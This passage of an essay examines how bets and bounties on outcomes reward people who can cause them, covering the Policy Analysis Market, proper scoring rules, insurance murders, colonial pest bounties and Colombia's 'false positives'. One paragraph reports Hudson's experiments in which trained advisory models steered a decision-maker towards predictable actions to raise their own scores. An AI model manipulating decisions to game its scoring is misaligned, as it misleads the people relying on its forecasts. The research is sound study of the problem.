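Supporters argued that a terrorist who bet would be helping officials, because his money would push up the price and they would know to investigate. According to an article from the Mises Institute, David Pennock, who had studied the reliability of such markets, told Wired that the bet "would reveal his hand".

This reply is hard to reconcile with the one about small stakes. A $100 bet would go unnoticed among thousands of others in a busy market. The designers expected a thin market, where a plotter's $100 might have moved the price a lot, but $100 from a hoaxer or someone with a hunch would have moved it just as much. Either way, officials would have had trouble telling a plotter's bet from other bets. To learn more, they would have needed to know who placed it, but the organisers had promised traders that DARPA would not find out.

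Terrorists might also have sold contracts on their own attack to make it look unlikely. They would have lost money when the attack happened, but the $100 limit would have made the loss trivial. They would have gained little, because a price drop from 5 cents to 3 is unlikely to persuade anyone to withdraw guards. Buying contracts on a target they had no plans to attack could have done more harm, by drawing guards away from the real one. Net Exchange had studied price manipulation in the laboratory from the start, which suggests that its designers took the problem seriously.

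A trader could also profit without an attack by buying contracts, spreading a rumour of one and selling at the higher price. Looney thought that experienced traders would check rumours and that gullible ones would soon run out of money. He was less confident about markets with little hard information, where people tend to follow trends and emotions. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly drove down the share price of the company that had made the faulty part, months before the official inquiry identified it. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, they did the same to that company's successor, apparently in error.

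Even an accurate price might not have been much use. Davies (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, asks what a government should do if the contract on an attack by Saudi Arabia suddenly shot up, since no leader could start a war over ten days of trading. Adding guards would be more realistic, but it leads to the problem DARPA's director raised. If the guards prevent an assassination, traders who correctly predicted it lose their money. Traders who expect this will not bid the price up, so the guards get no warning. Looney dismissed this objection because PAM was unlikely to offer such a contract, but that reply does not help anyone who wants a market on attacks.

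### Betting on deaths

Dorgan's strongest complaint was that it was obscene for someone to make money by betting on how many more American soldiers would die in Iraq. He also asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel about a US government website that took bets on his overthrow. Low betting limits don't answer these objections, which have nothing to do with incentives and apply as much to a $1 bet as to a $1 million one.

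Hanson replied that intelligence agencies have always paid people to tell them about bad things, and that among the things they do "this is one of the least reprehensible", as quoted in OODA Loop (2003). Agencies do pay some unpleasant informants, and a market would at least spare them from dealing with such people in person. But an agency normally knows who its informant is, so it can ask what else that person knows and stop paying an informant who turns out to be involved in the plot. Wyden said that anyone with inside information about an attack should call the FBI, which is good advice but won't bring in people who would only talk for money.

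The reply also does not cover winners who know nothing and just guess that many soldiers will die. They are harmless, but it is still reasonable to think that a government should not pay them.

### Hanson's study of the press

Hanson later tried to show statistically that better-informed journalists had taken his side. The blog post *terrorism futures* reproduces the abstract of his draft paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*. Independent raters scored 396 articles on a seven-point scale for how favourable they were to PAM. Hanson compared the scores with six signs that an article was well informed: whether it mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, how long after the dispute it appeared, how long it was, whether it was news or opinion, how prestigious the publication was, and how often the publication came out.

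All six predicted a more favourable article. By his model, a 2,000-word news story that mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days later would solidly favour PAM.

The raters were independent, but the person who chose the six signs had helped design the market. Some of the signs also measure things other than knowledge. Most people with first-hand knowledge had worked on PAM, so an article that mentioned one of them would tend to include a defence of PAM. After a hundred days, most angry columnists had moved on, and the writers who remained may have been those who found the idea interesting. One commenter at Econlib suggested that people also need time to think up a justification for a bad idea.

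The study supports Hanson's complaint that the first reports were hostile and that few of their writers had looked closely at the plan. It can't show whether the market would have been safe, because even well-informed journalists in 2003 had no more trading data than anyone else.

### Forecasting attacks directly

Hanson spent two years denying that PAM was a market in terrorist attacks, then wrote *Designing Real Terrorism Futures*, about how such a market might work. Peter McCluskey, a stock market speculator, sets out its main ideas in his blog post *Terrorism Futures* (2005). Hanson argued that some people know useful things about terrorists' likely targets and methods, and that prices would not need to be very accurate to help. Separating risks of one in a thousand from risks of one in a million might be enough for a government to know which buildings to guard.

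To deal with moral hazard, Hanson suggested giving traders less anonymity. He also proposed hiding some prices to make it harder for attackers to find out that someone had leaked their plans. McCluskey thought hiding prices would be harder than it sounds, because an exchange would also have to hide the trades and even their effect on how much a trader had left to bet with. This secrecy, he thought, would discourage trading. He also doubted that governments would use the forecasts well, since they already spend a good deal of their counter-terrorism money on rewarding supporters.

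A limit on stakes is also much weaker for the rare events that interested Hanson. If the chance of an attack on a particular building is one in a thousand, a fair price for a $1 contract is a tenth of a cent, and $100 buys contracts that pay $100,000. At one in a million, the same $100 buys contracts that would pay $100 million, if anyone could be found to cover them. A safe market on specific attacks would therefore need to limit what each person can win rather than what they can stake. With a limit of $1,000 on winnings, the reward for an attack stays at $1,000 however unlikely the attack seemed.

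PAM never took a bet, so neither the senators nor the designers can cite what traders did as evidence. Its cancellation is poor evidence that the market was dangerous, because the senators had not heard about the limits and the Senate was already trying to close the office for other reasons. The arithmetic suggests that the pilot would not have given anyone a worthwhile reason to kill. But its designers had not set the limits mainly to deter killers. The limit of a few tens of dollars came from the small subsidy, and Looney attributes the $100 ceiling to negotiations with regulators over exempting PAM from the usual gambling laws. An exchange that earns a fee on every trade would have good reason to let people bet more.

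## Formal models of forecasters and prize seekers who can change the outcome

A low limit on bets shrinks the reward for causing harm but doesn't remove it. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether a better payment formula could remove it, and what that would cost the payer.

### A formula that rewards sabotage and one that doesn't

Suppose a town council wants to know how likely it is that the ferry will stop running for a day this winter. It pays a forecaster

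1 − (x − p)²

where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the ferry stops and 0 if it doesn't. (The unit could be $1,000.) Someone who says 50% gets 0.75 either way. Someone who says 100% gets 1 if the ferry stops and nothing if it keeps running.

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't affect the event earns most, on average, by stating their true belief. If q is the true probability, the average payment is

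q(1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − q)(1 − p²) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The forecaster chooses only p, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when p equals q, so an honest forecaster earns 1 − q(1 − q) on average.

A forecaster who can change q can earn more by making the outcome certain. At a 50% chance, an honest forecast earns 0.75. Stopping the ferry and forecasting 100% earns 1, and so does making sure it keeps running and forecasting 0%.

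Now suppose the council deducts 1 whenever the ferry stops. This lowers the average payment by q whatever the forecast was, so the best forecast is still the true probability. An honest forecaster now earns

1 − q(1 − q) − q = (1 − q)²

An honest forecaster's expected payment is 0.25 when q, the chance of a stoppage, is 50%, and 0 for someone who stops the ferry. Any rise in q lowers the payment, so the forecaster never gains by making a stoppage more likely. A deduction smaller than 1 would not work for every starting probability. With a deduction of k, the expected payment for an honest forecast changes at a rate of 2q − 1 − k as q rises, and when q is close to 1 that rate is positive unless k is at least 1.

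A forecaster who says 50% now owes the council 0.25 if the ferry stops, but an anonymous forecaster can disappear without paying. If the council can't collect debts, forecasters get nothing after a stoppage, whatever they forecast, so everyone does best by forecasting 0% and the council learns nothing. The council could instead pay a bonus of 1 when the ferry keeps running. The incentives are the same and nobody owes anything, but the council may have to pay as much as 2.

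### What a safe payment rule must look like

In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worked out which scoring rules give a forecaster who can shift the probabilities no reason to shift them against the payer's interests. They assumed that the payer puts a value on each possible outcome. Under such a rule, called principal-aligned, an honest forecaster's average payment is never lower when the payer's expected value is higher.

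They proved that a proper scoring rule is principal-aligned exactly when an honest forecaster's average payment can be written as g(m), where m is the payer's expected value and g is a convex function that never falls. ("Convex" means that its graph is straight or curves upwards.) If the forecast implies an expected value of m and the actual outcome is worth u to the payer, the payment is

g(m) + (u − m) × g′(m)

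where g′ is the slope of g. For the ferry, let the council value a running ferry at 1 and a stopped one at 0. Then m is 1 − p, the council's rule has g(m) = m², and the formula gives 1 − p² if the ferry runs and −(1 − p)² if it stops, as before.

When there are more than two outcomes, this safety requires giving up some information. Suppose a company values a punctual product launch at 100, a late one at 50 and a cancellation at 0. A launch that is certain to be late has an expected value of 50, and so does an even chance of a punctual launch or a cancellation. The payment depends on the forecast only through m, so a forecaster earns the same amount for reporting either one. The forecaster therefore has a reason to report the expected value honestly, but no reason to tell the company whether to expect a delay or a risk of cancellation.

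The rule also protects only one set of values. If the town's bus company wants the ferry to stop, a rule that never rewards harm to either the council or the company has to pay the same average amount at every q. Only a flat fee does that, and it gives the forecaster no reason to think about the question. An open bounty on a matter that divides the public has the same problem if it is meant to be safe for everyone.

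### Why the bill grows with the number of forecasters

A council that wants many opinions could apply the safe rule to each forecaster separately, but it would have to pay them all. Prediction markets with an automated market maker get many opinions for much less. Under a market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson devised, each person receives their own score minus the previous forecaster's. The intermediate scores cancel, so the council pays only the last score minus the starting one in total. If the plain ferry rule starts from a forecast of 50%, that total is never more than 0.25, even if a thousand people take part.

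The same subtraction removes the protection, because each score contains the deduction for a stoppage and subtracting one score from another cancels it. The table gives the average pay of someone who acts and then forecasts honestly.

| What the forecaster does | Plain rule | Rule with 1 deducted if the ferry stops | Own score minus that of an earlier 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chance at 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
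| Stops the ferry | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Keeps the ferry running | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who revises an earlier forecast of p₀ gains (q − p₀)² on average. This makes markets on unlikely events more dangerous than a single forecaster under the plain rule. If the chance of a stoppage is 2%, a lone forecaster earns about 0.98 by reporting that. Raising the chance to 60% would cut the forecaster's earnings to 0.76, because the event would be harder to predict. Sabotage pays only if it can push the chance above 98%. A trader who finds the price at 2% earns nothing on average if the chance stays there, but about 0.34 by raising it to 60%.

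Shi and his co-authors asked whether a cleverer mechanism could be both safe and cheap. To rule out useless mechanisms, they required that each forecaster gain at least c by thinking about the question. Under the corrected definition in their erratum, for any fixed answer a lazy forecaster might give, there must be some true probability at which honesty would earn at least c more. For the ferry rules, c is 0.25, which is what someone who always says 50% loses when the true probability is 0% or 100%.

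They then proved that if a rule is principal-aligned and honest forecasters never lose money on average, each forecaster must be able to earn at least c when the payer's best outcome is certain. If n forecasters correctly report that this outcome is nearly certain, the payer owes them about cn or more. A market scoring rule offers the same incentive for a total of c. With 100 forecasters and c = 0.25, any safe mechanism can cost at least 25, compared with 0.25 for the market. The council's safe rule would cost about 100.

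This worst case occurs when the payer has had good news. A company whose product is on schedule may not mind paying everyone who said it would be. The paper also covers payers who are unsure of their own values and forecasters who can do only certain kinds of damage. Under fairly broad conditions, a payer can then make any bounded scoring rule safe by adding a fixed bonus for each outcome, as the council did. But if forecasters can do something definitely harmful, and the rule always rewards them for getting closer to the truth, the payer's cost still grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

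Shi and colleagues conclude that letting people join such a mechanism freely may be impractical, since some may join only to collect the subsidy and contribute no information. They think it could work inside an organisation, where the number of employees limits the cost. This does little to help someone who wants to offer a bounty open to anyone.

### Extra accounts and outside bets

The proof doesn't cover a person who opens a hundred accounts. Under the council's safe rule, such a person still has no reason to stop the ferry. Each account earns less if the ferry stops, so the combined incentive to keep it running is a hundred times stronger than with one account. But the council would overspend its budget, because it pays a hundred times for one opinion. In a market scoring rule, extra accounts cost the payer nothing, because moving the forecast from 50% to 100% in ten steps earns exactly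 as much as moving it in one. However, they let a saboteur get round any limit on individual stakes.

Outside bets are worse, since they can reverse the incentive. If the unit is $1,000 and the chance of a stoppage is 50%, stopping the ferry costs a forecaster $250 in pay under the safe rule. But if the forecaster also holds 1,000 exchange contracts that each pay $1 if the ferry stops, stopping it raises the contracts' average payout from $500 to $1,000, which leaves the forecaster $250 better off overall. The council could raise its deduction to outweigh the contracts, but only if it knew about them. A principal-aligned rule is safe only when it covers everything the forecaster stands to gain or lose from the event.

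Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, put numbers on a related problem. In their model, experts can't change the event, but they have a stake in the decision that their forecasts will inform. For example, a city asks n experts about the risk of an extreme storm and spends more on flood barriers the higher their average answer. Some of the experts have ties to builders, and others own seafront property that would lose value. The city can't design any payment scheme that always leads to the decision it would have made with honest answers. In the worst case, the error in its spending is at least roughly

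(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n)

where γ is the total size of the experts' outside stakes, β is the city's budget for paying them, and ℓ is how steeply spending rises with their forecasts. Doubling the budget halves this minimum error, and so does doubling the number of experts. However, spreading a fixed budget over more experts gives each of them less reason to work at the forecast.

Bribes are easier to deal with than stakes the experts already hold, because a briber has to make a profit too. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a suitable payment rule makes bribery unprofitable if the payer's budget is large enough compared with what the briber stands to gain. Applying this to an open bounty would require guessing how much the richest interested stranger would gain, which could be a great deal.

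### Traders who decide the result together

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model a market in which the traders' own actions settle the contract. The two traders are called Alice and Bob (this Bob is unrelated to the ferry). Each privately learns something that points to "yes" or "no". Alice trades first, with an automated market maker whose price starts at 50%. Bob may trade after her, but there is a known chance he won't turn up. Then both vote, and the contract pays the average of their votes: 1 for two yeses, 0.5 for a split and 0 for two noes. Anyone who has traded votes for whatever makes them the most money, but if Bob hasn't traded, he votes honestly.

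Once Alice has pushed the price up, she always does better by voting yes, and Bob knows it. Under the quadratic rule used for the ferry, his profit is the square of the distance between the price she leaves and the final result. If she leaves the price at 60%, Bob earns 0.16 by voting yes with her and only 0.01 by voting no and splitting the vote. If she leaves it at 90%, he earns 0.01 by voting yes and 0.16 by voting no, so he votes against her. He breaks even at 75%. His private information doesn't matter in either case.

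Alice's strategy depends on how likely Bob is to trade, and the model has two types of equilibrium (situations in which neither trader could do better by changing plans).

When Bob is likely enough to trade, he and Alice collude in equilibrium without having to communicate. Alice moves the price to 75%, the highest level at which Bob will still go along with her. He then moves it to 100%, and both vote yes. If she thinks Bob is more likely to have received a "no", she moves the price to 25% instead, and both vote no. Together they take the most the market maker can lose, and Alice gets 75% of it. Under the logarithmic rule, another common formula, Bob will go along up to a price of 80%, and Alice gets about 68% of the total.

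When Bob is unlikely to trade, he will probably vote honestly, so Alice has to predict his vote. She sets the price at her real estimate of the average vote, counting her own. For example, if she is sure Bob won't trade and thinks there is a 75% chance he will vote yes, she plans to vote yes and sets the price at 87.5%. Observers can then often work out what she privately knew.

This happens only if the chance of Bob trading is very low. With the quadratic rule and Alice's 75% belief, it must be below about 4.6%. With the logarithmic rule, it can be as high as 20%, but only if Alice has no idea which way Bob will vote. If the model is a good guide, a company that opens a market on its own deadline would need nearly all of the people who control the deadline to stay out of the market, not just most of them.

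In the model, accuracy is also a poor test of whether a market is harmless. Whenever Bob trades, the final price matches the result perfectly because he has just decided the result. Even in the equilibrium where prices are informative, the market may change Alice's vote.

Chakraborty and Das deliberately chose an extreme case, in which two people each have half the say in the outcome. They leave out large elections, where one vote hardly matters. They also sketch a version with extra voters who don't trade and find the same two types of equilibrium, although the traders' private information then has more effect. Their closest real example is Augur, where the people who report what happened can also bet on it.

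### Bets on a price that the bettor can push

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models a contract that pays $1 if the price of an asset anyone can buy is above a certain level at closing time. A manipulator buys the contract and then, just before the close, buys enough of the asset to push its price above that level. Dealers in the asset can't tell whether a late order comes from a manipulator or from someone with real news. The more manipulation they expect, the less they move their prices in response to late orders, so a manipulator makes more money by manipulating only some of the time.

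The possibility of manipulation costs ordinary buyers of the contract money even when nobody manipulates the price. After any purchase of the contract, dealers treat a late order for the asset as a possible attempt to push up the asset's price, so they raise that price less than they otherwise would. This makes the closing price slightly less likely to favor the contract's buyer. Unlike a manipulator, an ordinary buyer can't offset this by pushing the price. The market maker that sold the contract gains when the buyer is less likely to win, so it has less reason to stop the manipulation than one might expect.

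Earlier research found that attempts to manipulate prediction markets did little damage to their accuracy, and sometimes improved it. In those cases, the manipulator pushed the market price away from the truth, which gave better-informed traders a reason to bet against them. Here, the manipulator instead changes the outcome that traders are betting on.

The model implies that pushes should matter most for contracts that last a few minutes and settle on the price at a single instant. Dai and colleagues found this in the data. When Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange, launched a five-minute bitcoin contract in February 2026, net order flow on the crypto exchange Binance rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each close. The rise was about 7% for the fifteen-minute contract. Part of the price movement at the five-minute closes reversed within ten seconds, which would not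 have happened if the late orders had reflected news.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster may also affect an event just by publishing a forecast. If an expert predicts high inflation, people may rush to buy things before prices rise, which makes prices rise. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models the true probability as moving towards the forecast p, from q to αp + (1 − α)q, where α measures the forecaster's influence. The payer can also audit forecasters and fine them, and the average fine rises with the square of the gap between p and q.

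Under a quadratic rule, the forecast that earns the most is

p = q + α(2q − 1) / (A + 2 − 4α)

where A is the strength of the audits. (This holds as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive and p comes out between 0 and 1.) Suppose an event has a 70% chance and α is 0.2. Without audits, the best forecast is about 77%, which pulls the true chance up to about 71%. If A is 10, the best forecast is 70.7%.

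Heavier fines reduce the exaggeration but never fully remove it. Chan proved that under any strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecast does not earn the most unless the true chance is exactly 50% or the event is already certain to happen or not to happen. A very small exaggeration brings an even smaller fine, which is always less than the gain from making the event more predictable. Whether the forecaster should overstate or understate the chance depends on how people react. If a forecast of an easy election win keeps the favourite's supporters at home, the forecaster earns more by understating the favourite's chances.

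Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and keeping the audits. The forecaster then gains nothing from the event and avoids fines by being honest. This is close to an ordinary salary with supervision, which outcome bounties are meant to make unnecessary. The scheme also needs an auditor with some idea of the true probability. Chan points out that it isn't clear how to fine an algorithm.

### Making forecasters compete

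*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) models a forecaster who advises a decision-maker, with AI systems in mind. The adviser gives a forecast for each possible action, and the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happens. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the adviser is honest, the decision-maker chooses the 50% action and the adviser scores −0.69 on average. If the adviser falsely claims that this action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the other one, so the false forecast is never tested. The adviser's average score rises to −0.56 because the result of the 25% action is easier to predict.

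Earlier work had proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can stop a single adviser from gaining by steering the choice toward a more predictable action. Hudson proposes using at least two advisers and paying each one their own score minus the average score of the others. Such a switch then raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains from it. Hudson proved that in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all advisers alike, only these zero-sum rules can achieve this. Advisers may still be wrong about the actions not taken, although a rival can profit from exposing a big enough error.

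Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where another randomly generated network set the true probabilities. The training deliberately rewarded the models for influencing the decision. Models that trained alone learned to steer the decision towards predictable outcomes. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early on. Models that trained against a competitor became more accurate on both measures, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also removed the steering from models that had already learned it. It did so fastest when the competitors made somewhat different predictions, and in that version it worked better than removing the reward for influence.

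The theorems assume that all advisers know the same true probabilities, which fails when one of them secretly plans sabotage. Suppose two forecasters both believe that the ferry has a 50% chance of stopping. One of them secretly arranges to stop it, forecasts 100%, and earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 more than the other. This is the same profit as in the last column of the table, since Hudson's payment with two forecasters is also one score minus another. If the rival knew about the plan, they would also forecast 100% and the saboteur would gain nothing. Zero-sum competition removes the reward for changes that everyone can foresee, such as the effects of a public decision, but keeps the reward for secret ones. It also cancels the deduction that made the council's rule safe, so a payer can't simply combine that rule with zero-sum competition.

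Competition also fails if one person controls both forecasters. Their combined pay is then zero whatever they report, so even a small outside interest is enough to determine what they report.

### Prizes that can't go below zero

In the models described so far, the payer knows which outcomes are bad, and the forecaster or trader does harm on purpose. A prize can also reward harm done by people who mean well, because its payout can't go below zero.

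Impact markets are one example. In their simplest form, described in the Astral Codex Ten post *Impact Markets*, a charitable funder announces that it will give money to people who have already done something good. In more elaborate versions, a project sells certificates to investors, who hope that a funder will buy them later. In 2022, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt warned in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that a disastrous project's certificates are worth zero, the same as those of a project that achieved nothing.

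Consider a project with a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 300 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60

If a funder pays 100 for a success, the project's maker earns 60 on average, so the project is profitable if it costs less than 60 to run. The maker would prefer it to a safe project that is certain to do 50 units of good and earn 50. The maker's average income would still be 60 if the possible harm were 3 million units instead of 300.

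An investor who agrees that the project is a bad idea can still pay up to 60 for its certificates without expecting to lose money. Betting against the certificates doesn't help either. In the discussion under the essay, one participant gives the example of a harmful project with a 10% chance of ending up with certificates worth $1 million. Their fair price today is $100,000, and anyone who sells them short for less because the project is harmful will lose money on average, since the eventual payment doesn't account for the harm.

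Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that it would be enough for funders to judge projects by what a sensible person would have expected at the start, and to refuse to reward gambles that happened to pay off. After a success, hindsight makes the original risk look smaller than it was. Careful funders also can't bring the price down if a careless one will pay, because the price depends on the highest offer. An open bounty has the same weakness, except that here it is the least careful payer who matters. Ordinary charities also need only one enthusiastic donor, but they usually have to convince that donor before anyone knows how the project will turn out.

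A team that was building such a market replied that prize contests have long existed without routinely causing catastrophes, and that anyone with money can already reward whatever they like. The team also saw a large benefit for funders. A funder who expects one project in ten to succeed has only a tenth as many projects to evaluate if it waits for the results, and investors can look for good projects that the funder would never have heard of.

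The record of prize contests is reassuring for most subjects, because a failed aeroplane or a bad essay does limited damage to the public. It is weaker evidence about the fields that most worried Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, such as virology and machine learning, where a risky experiment that fails could do far more harm than any success could do good. In those fields, we would expect long stretches without a disaster even if the incentives were bad.

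The payer can remove the floor only if it can take money away. In the example, the project stops being profitable only if the maker loses more than 150 after a failure, since 0.4 × 150 cancels the average prize of 60. The council had the same problem with forecasters who owed it 0.25. A payer who doesn't know the participants' identities can take only what they deposited in advance, and a deposit large enough to cover a serious disaster would keep out nearly everyone, including the people the prize was meant to attract.

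## What life insurance, pest bounties and rewards for killing have led to

The formal models predict that someone will do harm when it pays well enough, but not how often. Insurers, colonial health officials and armies have all paid for outcomes that the people collecting the money could cause themselves, and some left good records. Life insurance, which pays out when a particular person dies, has one of the longest histories.

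### Wagers on strangers' lives

In eighteenth-century Britain, people could insure a stranger's life, and they also bet on lives without an insurer. *Earl of March v Pigot*, a 1771 court case, concerned two young heirs who had bet on whose father would die first. When they made the bet, one of the fathers had already died earlier that day, but his son had not yet heard. The son refused to pay, and Lord March, who had taken over the other side of the bet, sued for the 500 guineas and won.

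Until Parliament banned the practice in 1745, merchants could insure ships and cargoes in which they had no stake. This made it easier to lose ships fraudulently, according to the legal reference service i-law. The *Life Assurance Act 1774* then dealt with lives and other events. It established the rule now called insurable interest, under which a policy is void unless the policyholder stands to lose by the event insured against. The Act also requires every policy to name the person who benefits, and limits the payout to the value of that person's interest.

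The limit on the payout matters as much as the ban. If a borrower owes £500 and the lender can insure the borrower's life only for that amount, the borrower's death leaves the lender no better off than repayment would. Macey and Enriques, who want a similar rule for prediction markets, note that the law also prohibits insuring a house against fire for twice its value. But a lender who no longer expects repayment would still gain from the borrower's death under a £500 policy.

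In the preamble to the 1774 *Act for regulating Insurances upon Lives*, Parliament objected to "a mischievous kind of gaming" and did not mention killing, so it doesn't seem to have been reacting to a wave of murders. Later criminal cases provide better evidence of murder.

In 1878, Benjamin Hunter had John Armstrong, a Philadelphia music publisher who owed him money, attacked and killed in Camden, New Jersey. Hunter held insurance on Armstrong's life, and as a creditor he had the sort of interest that the law accepts for such insurance. New Jersey hanged Hunter, and in 1886 the US Supreme Court ruled that a murderer could not collect insurance on his victim's life.

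Earle Dennison, an Alabama nurse, insured the life of her two-year-old niece with three companies, for $6,500 in total, and poisoned the child with arsenic in 1952. After the state executed Dennison, the girl's father sued the insurers for selling policies to someone with no insurable interest in the girl's life. In *Liberty National Life Insurance Co. v. Weldon* (1957), the Alabama Supreme Court upheld an award of $75,000 against them. The ruling gave insurers a reason to check who was buying, since a careless sale could cost them more than the policy's payout.

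Buyers can also lie about their insurable interest. Helen Golay and Olga Rutterschmidt befriended homeless men in Los Angeles and insured their lives while posing as relatives or fiancées. The women killed two of the men in staged hit-and-run accidents, in 1999 and 2005, and collected about $2.8 million. A jury convicted them of murder in 2008.

These convictions are strong evidence that insurance money motivates some murders. We can't count those murders from convictions, because a poisoning that a doctor mistakes for illness never reaches a court. But the rate must be very low, given that hundreds of millions of people are insured. Most beneficiaries are relatives who would suffer a loss that money can't make up for, and insurers know their names. Neither restraint would apply to a stranger who bought an anonymous contract on the same life.

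### Hanoi's rat tails

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared that rats would bring bubonic plague from southern China. Rats had infested the city's new sewers, and some were climbing the pipes and coming out of toilets in French homes. When Vietnamese sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt the rats, the city offered a bounty.

The historian Michael Vann found the results by accident in a French colonial archive, in a file on the "destruction of animals in the city". He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that the file held about a hundred forms with daily totals for two districts from April to July 1902. The totals started at a few hundred rats, soon commonly reached between 7,000 and 14,000, and passed 20,000 on one day. They then fell to a few dozen and finally to zero, with no explanation in the file. Vann pieced together the rest from other archives, memoirs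 and medical records.

City officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked for only the tails and paid roughly a penny for each, according to Vann in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018). After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails on the outskirts of the city. People had been cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Investigators then found rat farms in suburban villages and a smuggling network across northern Vietnam.

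Two separate mistakes made this possible. The city paid for tails, which hunters could cut off without killing the rat. Demanding the whole body would have fixed the first mistake, but people could still have farmed rats and killed them for the money. To prevent farming, the city would have needed to pay less than the cost of raising a rat, which was hard when the price was already about a penny, or to pay for a fall in the number of rats, which nobody could measure.

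The archival evidence for the bounty and the daily totals is good, and Vann's account of the fraud rests on several kinds of source. But nobody knows what share of the tails came from farms or smugglers. The totals could have risen because hunters got better at catching sewer rats, and fallen because the rats became scarce or the city stopped paying. It is also unclear whether the bounty increased the number of rats in Hanoi. Smugglers could have made the danger of plague worse if they brought in live rats, but mostly wasted the city's money if they brought only tails.

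### The Delhi cobras

The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) finds little historical evidence for a similar, more famous story, which it calls apocryphal. In that story, the British in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the breeders released the snakes when the government stopped paying. The German economist Horst Siebert named this the "cobra effect" in 2001.

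*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society, reports a search of newspapers and government records. The society clearly wants people to think better of snakes, but it quotes its documents at length. It found real bounties, along with rumours of breeding, in Madras, Bombay and Bengal, but no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution anywhere. None of its documents places the story in Delhi.

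The rumour that some people bred cobras for bounties goes back at least to 1873. The year before, the Madras government had begun paying two annas for each venomous snake. It paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. After spending £15,728 in a year, it halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper mentioned the allegation of breeding, but added that the scrubland of Madras seemed to have an endless supply of wild cobras. The rise in claims is weak evidence of breeding, because a new reward would also get more people to look for wild snakes.

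By 1877, officials in Bombay had "little doubt" that higher rewards for killing snakes would encourage people to breed them, though they cited no example. Ten years later they asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether rumours of breeding were true. Phipson's *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* records the reply of the society's secretary, who called breeding "highly improbable". He knew of no cobras that had bred in captivity. He thought the rumours came from people who found snake eggs, kept them until they hatched and claimed a reward for any venomous young. Some people might also have kept pregnant vipers until they gave birth.

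Phipson saw little harm in this, and it did kill snakes. But many wild hatchlings die young anyway, and the government paid as much for one as for an adult that was already a danger to people. Phipson's reply also weakens an argument by Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office. Fayrer wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because snakes take so long to grow, but someone who could claim for hatchlings would not have to wait. Phipson's point about captivity is a better reason to doubt that anyone bred cobras.

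Politicians went on treating the rumour as fact. In 1907 a member of Parliament asked the government to consider ending the rewards, saying they encouraged snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes (Hansard, 1907). The minister replied that there was no need to intervene because the rewards cost only about £200 a year across India. He did not say whether the claim about breeding was true.

Officials committed the best-documented fraud in India's wildlife bounty schemes. Because they certified the kills, they could cheat without breeding animals. Friends of Snakes Society reports that Fayrer had described cases in which officials falsified records or paid inflated claims.

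### Colombia's false positives

The Colombian army's rewards for combat kills led soldiers to murder civilians and report them as guerrillas killed in battle. Colombians call these victims "false positives". Families searching for missing relatives found them buried far from home, and learned that soldiers had dressed them as guerrillas.

In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a tribunal set up under the 2016 peace agreement, counted 6,402 victims for the years 2002 to 2008. It raised the figure to 7,837 in April 2026 (*More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military*). Colombia One's *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives* explains that the increase came from covering more years and comparing more databases, not necessarily from newly discovered crimes. In November the tribunal added 124 victims, for a total of 7,961 between 1990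 and 2016 (El Espectador, *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos*, 2026).

The tribunal has investigated some of these deaths in more detail than others. By June 2026 it had made formal findings on 2,374 victims and fully identified 1,956 of them, according to El País' *De 2.374 falsos positivos determinados por la JEP* (2026). The total for all the deaths is still an official count, but the evidence about how and why soldiers killed comes from the cases with formal findings.

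One of the most detailed investigations, by the JEP (2025), reviewed 796 deaths on the Caribbean coast that 19 military units had reported as combat kills between 2002 and 2008. It found that 604 of them, about 76%, were murders. The victims included 26 children and 14 women. The tribunal took statements from 246 former soldiers, from privates to generals, and examined some 300,000 pages of records. The 76% can't be applied to the whole army, because it covers only those units, in a region that the tribunal had singled out as one of the worst.

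It found a mixture of rewards and threats. A 2004 army circular set a minimum number of kills and captures for commanders who wanted a particular medal. A 2005 defence ministry directive offered between 4 million and 5 billion pesos, roughly $1,700 to $2.2 million at the time, for capturing or killing the leaders of armed groups and drug traffickers. Ordinary soldiers got smaller rewards, which witnesses from one unit said included extra leave, special lunches, bicycles, clothes, shoes and household appliances.

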